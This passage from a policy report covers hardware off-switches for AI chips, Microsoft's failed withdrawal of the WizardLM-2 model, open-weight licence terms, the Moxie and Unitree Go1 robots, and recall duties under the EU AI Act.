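Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly defend those checks, not disabling. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, argues that chips already transmit their temperature and power use, so adding a location check to that data would require little technical change. It also objects to the trade associations' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the act takes effect, since nobody can test tracking worldwide without first deploying it. That seems a fair reply about tracking, but it would be a poor reason to install an off-switch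 without long testing, because a faulty off-switch could stop a data centre rather than just misreport a chip's location.

### Whether buyers could accept it

Many foreign buyers would object to an off-switch even if it were perfectly secure. A country whose hospitals, banks and armed forces relied on such chips would have to worry that the issuing government might disable them in any later dispute over trade or territory. Ansari considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering and rates remote disabling as politically speculative. The worry was fairly abstract when China summoned Nvidia in 2025, but became less so in June 2026, when customers around the world lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of one letter from the Commerce Department.

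Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) argues that even the milder measures could drive customers away. Its author, a former member of Congress, voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, which they advertised as free of those rules. The author fears the same will happen with AI chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

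The satellite case is a reasonable warning, because buyers had alternatives and used them. Huawei's figures are much weaker evidence about the effects of tracking or disabling, because they cover sales inside China, where American rules already limited what Nvidia could sell and no exported chip yet had a compulsory tracker. Better evidence would be a country that could buy freely from either company and chose Huawei because of the Chip Security Act.

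Supporters of the mechanisms reply that without them, buyers may get no chips at all. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that if the US government could locate and deactivate smuggled chips, it would have less reason to restrict sales to the countries they pass through. A Malaysian data-centre company might well accept a tracker, and perhaps even a licence, in return for a reliable supply.

But the bargain has become harder to offer. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chinese companies had been using computing power there to train AI models. Renting chips over the internet does not move them, so a location check would not detect it. To satisfy Washington, the Malaysian company would have to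 prove who was using its chips as well as where they were.

Petrie and colleagues address the fear of leverage differently. They would publish the whole design so that every government could inspect it, and could require several states to agree before anyone changed the rules. Their baseline ruleset would also let some uses continue after a licence lapsed. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their pause button to nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, in which countries accept limits because their rivals accept them too.

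Shared control might reassure buyers, but it would defeat Foster's purpose of disabling smuggled chips in China. For that, the United States must be able to refuse a licence without China's consent, and perhaps without anyone else's. If a majority of several governments could renew a chip's licence, the chip might keep running in Shenzhen despite US objections. The same hardware could serve either purpose, since only the list of signatories would change, but a buyer would want to know who could change that list after the chips arrived.

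## Microsoft's attempt to withdraw the WizardLM-2 model

The developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies that other people have downloaded, so a buyer who fears that a foreign government will disable its AI chips can at least run a model that nobody can disable. Microsoft encountered this limit in April 2024, when it published a language model called WizardLM-2 and tried to withdraw it a few hours later.

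### A missed test

On 15 April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers in Beijing announced three versions of its WizardLM-2 model and posted the weights of two of them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The larger, built on an open model from the French company Mistral, had 141 billion weights, and the smaller had 7 billion. On its Hugging Face account, WizardLM, the team promised the third version, with 70 billion weights, "in the coming days".

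Microsoft removed the weights within hours. The team apologised and said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new process, and had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. Such tests measure how readily a model produces abusive, threatening or obscene text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) repeats a report from The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. The team said it would finish the test quickly and put the model back. Its account later announced a research paper but did not announce the model's return.

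By then several people had copies, and they posted them on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The article concluded that nobody could now effectively remove the model from the internet. A copy that alpindale uploaded on 16 April, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, is still on Hugging Face and has had 9,808 downloads in a single month. MaziyarPanahi's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* provides compressed versions that use as few as two bits for each weight instead of the usual sixteen. In principle, that shrinks the larger model from about 280 gigabytes to 35, small enough for a good desktop computer. The commercial host Featherless also offers the model, as its *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) shows.

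The withdrawal cut some people off. The team also made its older models private. People had been downloading these models over 100,000 times a month, so Hugging Face warned that some demonstration programs would fail. Programs that fetched the weights from the team's page each time they started would have stopped working, but saved copies would have been unaffected.

WizardLM-2 may not have been very toxic. OctoAI, a cloud host that kept offering the larger version after Microsoft withdrew it, had the testing company Vijil try it on 9,900 prompts. It scored 98.33 out of 100, where a higher score means less toxic, against 89.46 for the Mistral model it was built on. OctoAI also reported 92.93 for an older Mistral chat model, but the category scores it published for that model average about 98.5, so WizardLM-2 was no better. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, and Vijil's test was not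 Microsoft's. Still, anyone who wanted a toxic model could already download Mistral's. Microsoft was fairly lucky that its researchers had missed a toxicity test rather than a test for something worse.

### Why deleting the page was not enough

A downloaded copy of WizardLM-2 runs without any connection to Microsoft. Unlike Gemini on customers' own servers, it does not depend on a key that the supplier can withhold. When Microsoft deleted the model's page, it only stopped people from downloading new copies there.

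Microsoft's team had also released both versions under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Its copyright permission is expressly "perpetual" and "irrevocable" and covers passing copies on to others. Only the patent rights can end, if a user files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent. The licence therefore allowed people to repost WizardLM-2, and Microsoft had no obvious ground for asking Hugging Face to remove their copies.

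Microsoft could have argued that the licence was never valid, because its researchers had no authority to publish the model without the safety board's approval, but there is no sign that it did. The argument looks weak, because the weights had appeared on Microsoft's official Hugging Face page and a stranger downloading them could not have known that an internal approval was missing.

### Licences that a developer can end

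Some developers publish weights on stricter terms. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), Meta may end the licence if the user breaches any term, and the user must then "delete and cease use of" the model, including its weights, code and documentation. Meta does not have to give notice or allow time to fix the breach. A user who files a lawsuit against anyone, claiming that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property, loses the licence automatically on the day of filing. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same clauses.

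Meta can require a user to delete Llama only if that user has breached the license. The breach can be serious, such as using Llama for fraud, or trivial, such as forgetting to put "Built with Llama" on a website. If Meta had made Microsoft's mistake, it could have asked users to delete the model, but those who had followed the rules could have refused.

It is less clear what a user must delete after adapting the model. Suppose a bank has trained Llama further on its own loan files. The bank owns its modifications, but the duty to delete covers any portion of Meta's model. The adapted file consists mostly of the numbers that make up that model, slightly changed, so the bank would probably have to delete it. The bank could presumably keep the loan files and perhaps a separate record of the changes, though that record would be useless without the original model.

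Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because a training program, not a person, produces them. If copyright does not apply, Meta would have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only people who have agreed to it. The licence treats using the model as agreement, but someone who got it from a file-sharing site without seeing the terms could dispute that.

### How a developer might find a breach

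Meta cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. In the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, it asks the public to report violations. The policy does not give individuals or companies based in the European Union any rights to the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. If a designer in Munich gets a copy anyway, it will work exactly as it does in Chicago. If the designer uses it privately, Meta will almost certainly never know.

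Commercial products are easier to check. In March 2026 the programming-tools company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor until it confirmed this, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) adds that Moonshot's employees had also examined the model. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, so Kimi was still recognisable after a great deal of retraining.

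Cursor used Moonshot's model through an authorised partnership with Fireworks, a cloud host, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026). If Cursor had lacked permission, Moonshot would have known whom to sue. But when a company uses a model only for its own paperwork, the developer has no product to examine.

A developer that wins in court gets an order requiring the defendant to delete the model, but then has to trust the defendant to search every backup disk. A large company with auditors would probably comply, but a criminal gang would not.

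### Licences of the leading open models in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* ranks four Chinese models highest, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The table below gives the licences for these model families, in most cases for a slightly earlier version, and adds Google's and Meta's models for comparison. The details come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, which includes the full licence; van Weelie's *Tencent releases Hy4 preview* (2026); CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models* (2026); and Codersera's guide to open models, which also covers Google's Gemma.

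| Model | Licence | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | No termination clause |
| Tencent Hy4 preview | Apache 2.0 | Irrevocable, apart from patent rights |
| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | No termination clause |
| GLM-5 | MIT | No termination clause |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Irrevocable, apart from patent rights |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Any breach, or certain lawsuits |

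MIT is another standard open-source licence, only a few sentences long. Unlike Apache 2.0, it does not describe the permission it grants as irrevocable, so DeepSeek could in theory announce that it was revoking the licence. Companies that had built products relying on the licence would have a good case for ignoring the announcement.

Moonshot's licence has stricter commercial terms. A company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months must sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Internal use is exempt. BestHub reports that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, bars all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. These terms let a developer sue more people, but they would not let it recall a model it found to be faulty.

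### What can still be done after release

Hosting platforms can remove copies. Hugging Face took down several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, though 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the platform left up similar models of Joe Biden. Removal makes a model harder for casual users to find, but determined users can move it to another site. When Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, its users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face. A platform that looked only for exact copies of a banned file would miss compressed versions like those of WizardLM-2.

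Cloud companies can refuse to run a model, and refusal is more effective when the model is very large. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 20 chips just to hold the model. Most people will therefore rent access. Databricks, which hosts Kimi models, may suspend a customer's access to them immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach of its terms. However, Artificial Analysis lists about 18 providers for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

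A government could pressure all the hosts in its territory at once. The newsletter Interconnected argues that Moonshot's new licence has made this easier for the United States. Previously, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit this, because downloading a published model could count as an exempt transfer of information. Now most hosts need a contract with Moonshot. The Commerce Department can block some transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and the government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Either step could stop American hosts from selling access to Kimi K3. Neither would disable a copy that a company had already downloaded for its own use, a problem that also applies to bills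 such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

The only sure way to keep control of a model is not to publish its weights. Microsoft kept control of the 70-billion-parameter version of WizardLM-2 because the team had not yet posted it when somebody noticed the missing test. A developer can also delay publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own service from 16 July 2026 until it published the weights on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so it could still have withdrawn the model during those 11 days. A similar delay would almost certainly have given Microsoft time to catch its mistake. It would help less against a danger that appears only once people have the weights and can train away the model's refusals.

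### What users gain

Many users are also drawn to open-weight models mainly because the developer loses control of them. If the hospital with the seven-day licence had run one instead, the model would have kept working despite the cut cable, an unpaid bill or a letter from the US Commerce Department. Red Hat (2026), which sells open-source software, recommends open models for systems with no outside connection. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, values being able to run AI without sharing personal data or intellectual property with the company that made it.

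This helps to explain why Chinese models are popular abroad, although price and quality matter too. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. A European ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own computers does not have to worry that Beijing will switch it off. The ministry could still lose access to later versions, replacement chips or a cloud host. Its copy would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

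The hospital would also have to maintain the model. If the developer discovered that the model missed a certain kind of bleed, it could post a warning and a corrected version, but it would not know which hospitals to contact. Someone at the hospital would have to see the warning, understand it and replace the model. A large teaching hospital might have staff for this, while a small one might be safer with a supplier that can stop a faulty model remotely, even if that risks an occasional outage.

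The release of WizardLM-2 seems to have done more good than harm. Users got a capable model, and no one has shown that the failed withdrawal hurt anybody. Mistakenly releasing a model that could break into company networks would be far more serious, because attackers could keep using their copies for years after the developer deleted its download page.

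## Two robots with remote links to their makers

A downloaded copy of WizardLM-2 can keep running without Microsoft's help, but a home robot may stop working when its maker closes a server. In December 2024, the owners of Moxie, a talking robot for children, learned that their robots were about to stop working for this reason because the maker had run out of money. In March 2025, security researchers reported that the Go1, a Chinese robot dog, had an undocumented link that could let outsiders take control of it.

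### Moxie and the end of its servers

Moxie is a small blue robot with a large, expressive face. The California company Embodied designed it with autistic children in mind. According to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Kids Goes Under, Robots Die*, the robot cost $799 and used large language models in the cloud to talk and answer questions.

In early December 2024 Embodied told customers that a funding round had failed and the company was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that every Moxie would stop working, probably within days. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* ruled out refunds, though people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days might get priority if someone bought the company or its assets. Repairs, warranties and the parents' app would also end. Customers paying by instalments had to ask their lender about the balance, so some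 families may have owed money on a robot that no longer worked. Embodied also provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

The company's terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice, and it described the few days' warning as a courtesy. A parent buying one toy cannot negotiate better suspension clauses, as business customers sometimes can. Better terms would not have helped much anyway, because the company had no money to pay a parent who sued.

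Ackerman's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reports that, at launch, the company said 90% of Moxie's processing happened on the robot. By the end, Moxie could perform none of its interactive or learning functions without the cloud. Perhaps the balance had changed as Embodied made more use of language models, or perhaps the robot had always needed the other 10%. Either way, a buyer would have learned more by asking what Moxie could do without an internet connection.

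### A server at home

Embodied initially told customers that nobody could replicate its cloud services locally, but on 20 December it announced a plan to do roughly that. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* describes OpenMoxie, a program that runs on a computer in the owner's home and performs the basic functions of Embodied's servers.

The program was not enough by itself, because the robots still tried to connect to Embodied's servers. In the letter accompanying its *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told owners to install one last update over the internet before it closed those servers, by 30 January at the latest. A Moxie put away for a February birthday would have missed the update, and its owner might have had no way to get it working again.

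Embodied offered no technical support or warranty for OpenMoxie and directed owners with questions to a Reddit group. The instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project, list daily missions, reading and exercises among the activities that still work, but not some newer ones, such as Ocean Explorer and Story Maker. A parent comfortable running a home server could therefore keep much of the robot working. Other parents needed help from a technical friend, and every parent depended on a failing company's staff choosing to write the software.

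### What the Go1's link allowed

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, released the Go1 robot dog in 2021, and it sold in the United States for less than $4,000. Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found that it came with a remote-access service. Anyone with the right access could see where connected robots were, watch through their cameras and control their movements. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, though only two were active when the researchers looked. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed.

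AHA!, a group of hackers in Austin, Texas, published the formal disclosure, *CVE-2025-2894*, on 27 March 2025. The group classified the service as hidden functionality because the Go1's documentation did not mention it, and warned that the service could give Unitree, as well as outsiders, complete control of a robot. According to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*, a researcher had publicly drawn attention to the problem in December 2023, more than a year before Unitree acted.

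Unitree replied that this was a vulnerability, not a backdoor. In a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it said that hackers had illegally obtained a key from the outside company that ran the service. Unitree argued that a backdoor requires concealment and intent, and that it had not concealed the service, since owners could find the program among the robot's files. It said the service was meant to let customers operate their own robots remotely, and that the Go1 was offline unless its owner connected it.

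Unitree's argument about concealment is weak, since few people search a new robot's files for programs missing from the manual. Its case on intent is better. Makris told Axios that the researchers could not tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had just been sloppy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security, but the published evidence does not establish that. Either way, someone else could operate the robot without the owner's agreement. Makris and Finisterre argued that the user, not the manufacturer, should decide whether to enable such a function.

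Unitree changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut the service down on 29 March. It said its newer robots used a more secure system. Later that year, the same researchers published a different flaw that allowed attackers to take over other Unitree robots. They had first contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. In February 2026, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, recorded weak protection of firmware updates, apparently across Unitree's whole current range. An attacker could alter an update and the robot would still accept it as genuine.

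### Why the two robots need different protection

Embodied wanted its Moxie robots to keep working, but they shut down because it could not pay for the servers. The Go1's owners were exposed to an override, and their robots would have seemed normal until somebody used it.

Advice that protects an owner from one of these failures can cause the other. Makris and Finisterre told Go1 owners to take the robot off the network permanently. A Moxie owner who did the same in 2024 would have disabled the robot immediately. A Moxie owner who wanted the service to continue might have welcomed another company taking over the servers, but under Embodied's terms that company would also have received the family's data. OpenMoxie avoids much of this conflict because the owner runs the server. An owner who wants open-ended conversation presumably still needs a language model, though, and may have to get it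 from another cloud company.

### Stopping a machine that moves

A talking robot falls silent when it loses its server, but a walking robot can fall over. Its motors keep it upright by constantly adjusting its legs, so cutting the power halfway down a staircase could drop it on anyone below.

Engineers design for a safe state, in which the machine can remain without endangering anyone. For a robot dog, this might mean lying on a level floor with its motors off. A drone has to land first, and a robot arm holding a heavy part needs brakes that lock when the power fails. The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting power immediately, bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power, and stopping it with the power still on. A robot dog on stairs needs a controlled stop and may have to take a few more steps before it stops.

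A remote operator cannot rely on commands alone to stop a walking robot safely. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second and the stop command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. The robot travels 30 centimetres before it starts braking, and another 60 if it brakes evenly over 0.8 seconds, for a total of 90. The operator may not see a child standing 50 centimetres away, and if the connection fails, the command never arrives. The robot therefore needs its own sensors and stopping routine, so that a remote party can request a stop but the robot controls how to carry it out safely.

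The same applies to an expiring licence. If a robot's permission lapses while it is carrying a patient's lunch, it should put the tray down and park before it stops working. Checking the licence before each job would be safer than checking it every few minutes. A hijacked robot may need to be an exception, since letting it finish the job could be more dangerous than stopping it immediately.

An attacker may also shut a robot down to cause harm. Makris described rebooting a Unitree robot as a simple attack, and the researchers published a demonstration of it. A reboot is a nuisance if the robot is lying down but could injure someone if it is climbing. People nearby therefore need a physical stop control that does not depend on the network or on software an attacker may have taken over. The EU AI Act likewise calls for a stop control that halts a high-risk system in a safe state.

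### Disclosure, fallback, escrow and support

The most direct remedy for a hidden override is to disclose every remote function before the sale. For the Go1, that would have meant telling buyers who could locate the robot, see through its camera, control it or change its software, and how to turn each function off. Disclosure cannot stop someone from using a stolen key, but it lets a university keep the robot out of its laboratories or block its remote connection.

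A local fallback is a set of functions that works without the maker. With one, Moxie might have kept its stored stories and exercises while losing open conversation. A fallback is easiest to build before the robot goes on sale, when the maker still has engineers and can test the robot with the internet disconnected. It also protects the owner during an ordinary network fault.

In software escrow, the supplier deposits what someone would need to keep a product running with an independent third party. The contract tells this escrow agent when to release the deposit, usually if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For a robot like Moxie, source code alone would not be enough. The deposit would also need:

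- the server software and instructions for running it;
- the speech and language models, or a tested way to connect substitutes;
- an update that lets the robot accept a new server, and a way to deliver it after the old servers close.

Escrow has several weaknesses. A supplier cannot deposit a language model that it rents from another company. An old deposit may not work with the current robots, so somebody has to test it regularly. Creditors may object to releasing code that is one of the few things left to sell. If the deposit includes the key that signs software updates, whoever obtains it could take control of every robot, which would recreate the Go1's problem. It would be safer to deposit a finished update that only redirects the robot to a server the owner chooses.

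Minimum support periods are meant for makers that could continue service but would rather not, and they help much less when a maker is insolvent. Suppose the servers and models behind a robot cost $4 a month. Five years of service would cost $240, or 30% of Moxie's price, and a company with 10,000 robots would need $2.4 million. If the company had already spent that money on salaries, it could not fund the service even if the law required it to. Putting the money in a separate trust when each robot is sold would solve this, but the robot would cost more, and a young company would have less cash to survive on.

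### What the rules of 2025 and 2026 require

Most of the American proposals concern support periods. Consumer Reports' *Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025), a model law for states to copy, defines a product to include the cloud infrastructure it needs, so a maker could not easily claim to still support a robot after closing the servers. The model law also calls for at least a year between the last sale and the end of support, whereas some of Embodied's customers had bought their robots within the month before it announced the closure.

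California's SB 898, which legislators considered in 2026, goes further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Connected consumer products* (2026) describes a version that would require at least five years of support and disclosure of the support period before purchase. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, makers would also have to notify customers before a product reaches the end of its life and again when it does. The Massachusetts Senate's bill, *Senate No. 3190*, would require makers to disclose a guaranteed support period for products sold from 1 January 2027 and forbid them to shorten it after the sale. New York legislators amended a similar bill, the New York State Assembly's *Connected consumer product end of life disclosure act* (2026), and sent it back to committee.

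Refresher's *Kupuješ nový smartfón?* reports that a Slovak law requires sellers to tell customers how long a device will receive free updates, if the maker has supplied that information. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers to deal with security flaws for at least five years, but its main duties did not yet apply in December 2026. Fixing security flaws is also a narrower duty than keeping a robot's language model running.

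Fewer rules cover hidden remote functions. Forkast reports that since July 2026 Connecticut has required makers of connected devices, including toys, to disclose cameras and microphones. Such a rule would have done little for buyers of the Go1, who presumably knew that it had a camera but not that strangers might be able to look through it.

California's SB 867, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bans the sale of toys for children under 16 if the toys contain companion chatbots. According to National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety*, parental controls and content filters do not exempt a toy. A new Moxie would probably fall under the ban, but the law does not give the owner of an abandoned robot a refund or a way to keep it working.

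In May 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked the Defense and Commerce departments and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine Unitree, mainly over its alleged ties to the Chinese military. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced mobile robots to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. It relied on a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to spy on Americans. The FCC did not give Unitree as a reason in its notice.

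New foreign-produced models generally can no longer get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. A maker can apply for an exemption, but according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), it must submit a plan to move production to the United States and details of its ownership and suppliers. Moving production does not remove a hidden remote service, and the ban does not cover a robot that an American company designs and builds in the United States with a similar undocumented link.

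Owners can keep the robots they already have, and shops can keep selling models the FCC has already authorised. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a waiver allows these models to receive software updates until 1 January 2029. The updates can fix security flaws, but they also preserve the maker's remote access to the robot. If the waiver lapses, owners may have to choose between replacing a robot that still works and running one that its maker can no longer update.

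## Who must stop an AI system after sale under EU law

The new rules for connected robots mostly cover what a maker must tell buyers and how long it must support a product. The EU AI Act makes certain companies responsible for stopping an unlawful system after they have sold it. It does not require them to keep a remote off switch, though some may struggle to meet their duties without one. These duties begin in December 2027 for most of the systems concerned.

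The Act distinguishes between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a software company launches a tool in January 2028 that ranks job applicants. Sixty employers buy it, of which 45 use it over the internet and 15 run a copy on their own servers. The software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer.

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format might not be high-risk, but one that scores people almost certainly would be.

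### The employer's stop control

*Article 14* of the amended Act requires the provider to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output. Those people must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider can build oversight measures into the tool or specify measures for the employer to carry out.

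Spain's AI agency, AESIA, interprets the stop control requirement in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which is not legally binding, as a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. Clear instructions for turning off the ranking in the employer's personnel software might therefore be enough.

For a recruitment tool, a safe state depends on what happens to the applicants. Suppose an employer has 800 applications and stops the tool after it has scored 500. If the software automatically rejects anyone without a score by Friday, stopping the tool would reject 300 people whom nobody has assessed. A safer design would hold all the rejection emails and put the 300 applications in a queue for a recruiter to read.

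The employer controls the stop button. Article 14 gives the provider no way to stop an installed copy against the employer's wishes, and an employer that has not noticed a problem has no reason to use the button.

### Who would notice a fault

Suppose the tool wrongly marks down people with career gaps, many of them women who have raised children. It rejects 60% of applicants overall but 75% of equally good applicants with a gap. An employer with 20 such applicants would see about 15 rejections instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. If each of the 45 employers using the hosted version had 20 such applicants, there would be about 675 rejections instead of 540, which is very unlikely to be chance. The provider is far more likely than a single employer to find the fault, if its contracts and data-protection law allow it to examine the results. It would see nothing from the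 15 installed copies unless those employers sent it their records.

Under Article 26, the employer must monitor the tool as the instructions direct. If the employer has reason to think that following them may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the employer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Discrimination in hiring affects a fundamental right, so an employer's duty to suspend use should apply once it knows about the career-gap fault.

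The provider may have to act sooner, because Article 20 applies once it has reason to consider that the tool does not conform to the Act, even if nobody has been harmed. The provider must then immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, "as appropriate", and inform distributors and deployers. If the tool also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes, together with any employer that reported the problem, and notify the authorities.

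### What recall can mean for installed copies

The Act defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market (full text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. The provider would withdraw the recruitment tool by ending sales, and recall it by, for example, disabling it for the 60 employers that already have it. Under these definitions, Microsoft's deletion of the WizardLM-2 page was a withdrawal but not a recall.

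A remote shutdown is one way to carry out a recall. The provider could disable the hosted version for all 45 employers in an afternoon. If the 15 installed copies have an expiring licence, it can refuse to renew it. If they were built to accept a stop signal, it can send one, but the signal may not arrive. If they have neither, it can only ask the employers to stop using them.

It is unclear whether a written request is enough. Since the definition of a recall covers measures "aiming to achieve" a result, a serious written request to all 15 employers would seem to count as one even if two ignored it. But Article 79, which sets out the authorities' powers, requires an operator to "ensure" that all appropriate corrective action is taken for every affected system it has supplied in the EU. This standard is stricter, though "appropriate" leaves some room for interpretation.

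An authority could hardly punish the provider for failing to do something technically impossible, but it could ask why the provider had sold a high-risk system it could not recall. The most sensible reading is probably that the provider needs a workable plan for each kind of copy. For a plain copy, that might be a contract term requiring the employer to delete the tool within five days of a recall notice and confirm the deletion in writing. An employer that kept using the tool after receiving a notice explaining the risk would probably be breaching Article 26 itself.

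The Act has no rule for compensating an employer that loses the tool halfway through a hiring round, so any compensation would depend on the contract and national law.

### What an authority can order

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law. If an authority has sufficient reason to think the recruitment tool presents a risk, it must evaluate the tool. If it finds the tool breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days.

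The deadline is about three weeks after the order. If the provider stopped renewing seven-day licences on the day of the order, the installed copies would stop in time. A thirty-day licence that had just been renewed would run nine days past the deadline, so the provider would also have to get the employers to stop using the tool.

A company that does not comply may face provisional measures, in which the authority itself prohibits, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system on its national market. The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system broke one of the Act's outright bans.

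To stop an installed copy, the authority would have to get the provider or the employer to act, because none of these powers gives it a technical means of shutting the copy down. It can address its order to either, because the Act's definition of an operator, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, includes deployers. An order to the employer is the surest way to stop a plain copy on a private server.

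This procedure is much slower than the US order against Claude Fable 5, which reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The EU's general market surveillance rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority decides, unless the matter is urgent. The slower pace seems better for a biased recruitment tool, since the employer can suspend it in the meantime. The authority would have to rely on the urgency exception for a model that was helping attackers break into hospitals.

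Since 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had sole responsibility, in place of national authorities, for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If Google sold a recruitment tool built on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise Google, while national authorities would still supervise the employers using it. The office can order a recall after notifying the national authority concerned. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income, or about €13,700 for a company with an annual income of €100 million.

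### When the customer becomes the provider

A customer can take over the provider's duties without intending to. *Article 25* lists three ways in which this happens:

- The customer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, as a recruitment agency might if it resold the tool under its own brand. The two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- The customer substantially modifies a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment, and if it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Retraining the tool on ten years of an employer's own hiring decisions might well qualify.
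- The customer changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that bought a general chatbot and set it up to rank CVs would probably become the provider of a recruitment system, and would then have to make sure that it had a stop control.

The company that first sold the system then stops being its provider under the Act. Amendments in 2026 specified what it must still give the new provider, including the technical documentation needed to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Failing to provide this help can now lead to a fine.

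The original company owes none of it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot supplier could probably meet this condition with a sentence in its usage policy. An employer that turned the chatbot into a high-risk system anyway would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the supplier's documents.

A change of provider can also separate the duty to stop a system from the ability to do so. Suppose the recruitment agency has resold the tool to 30 employers, but the original company still runs it on its own servers. If the tool turns out to be biased, the agency must recall it. Only the original company can switch it off centrally, but it no longer has a provider's duty to do so. Article 25 does require it to give the new provider "other assistance" needed to comply with the Act, which might include disabling the tool. The agency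 would be safer if its contract required the original company to act on shutdown requests within hours.

### Recalling a general-purpose model

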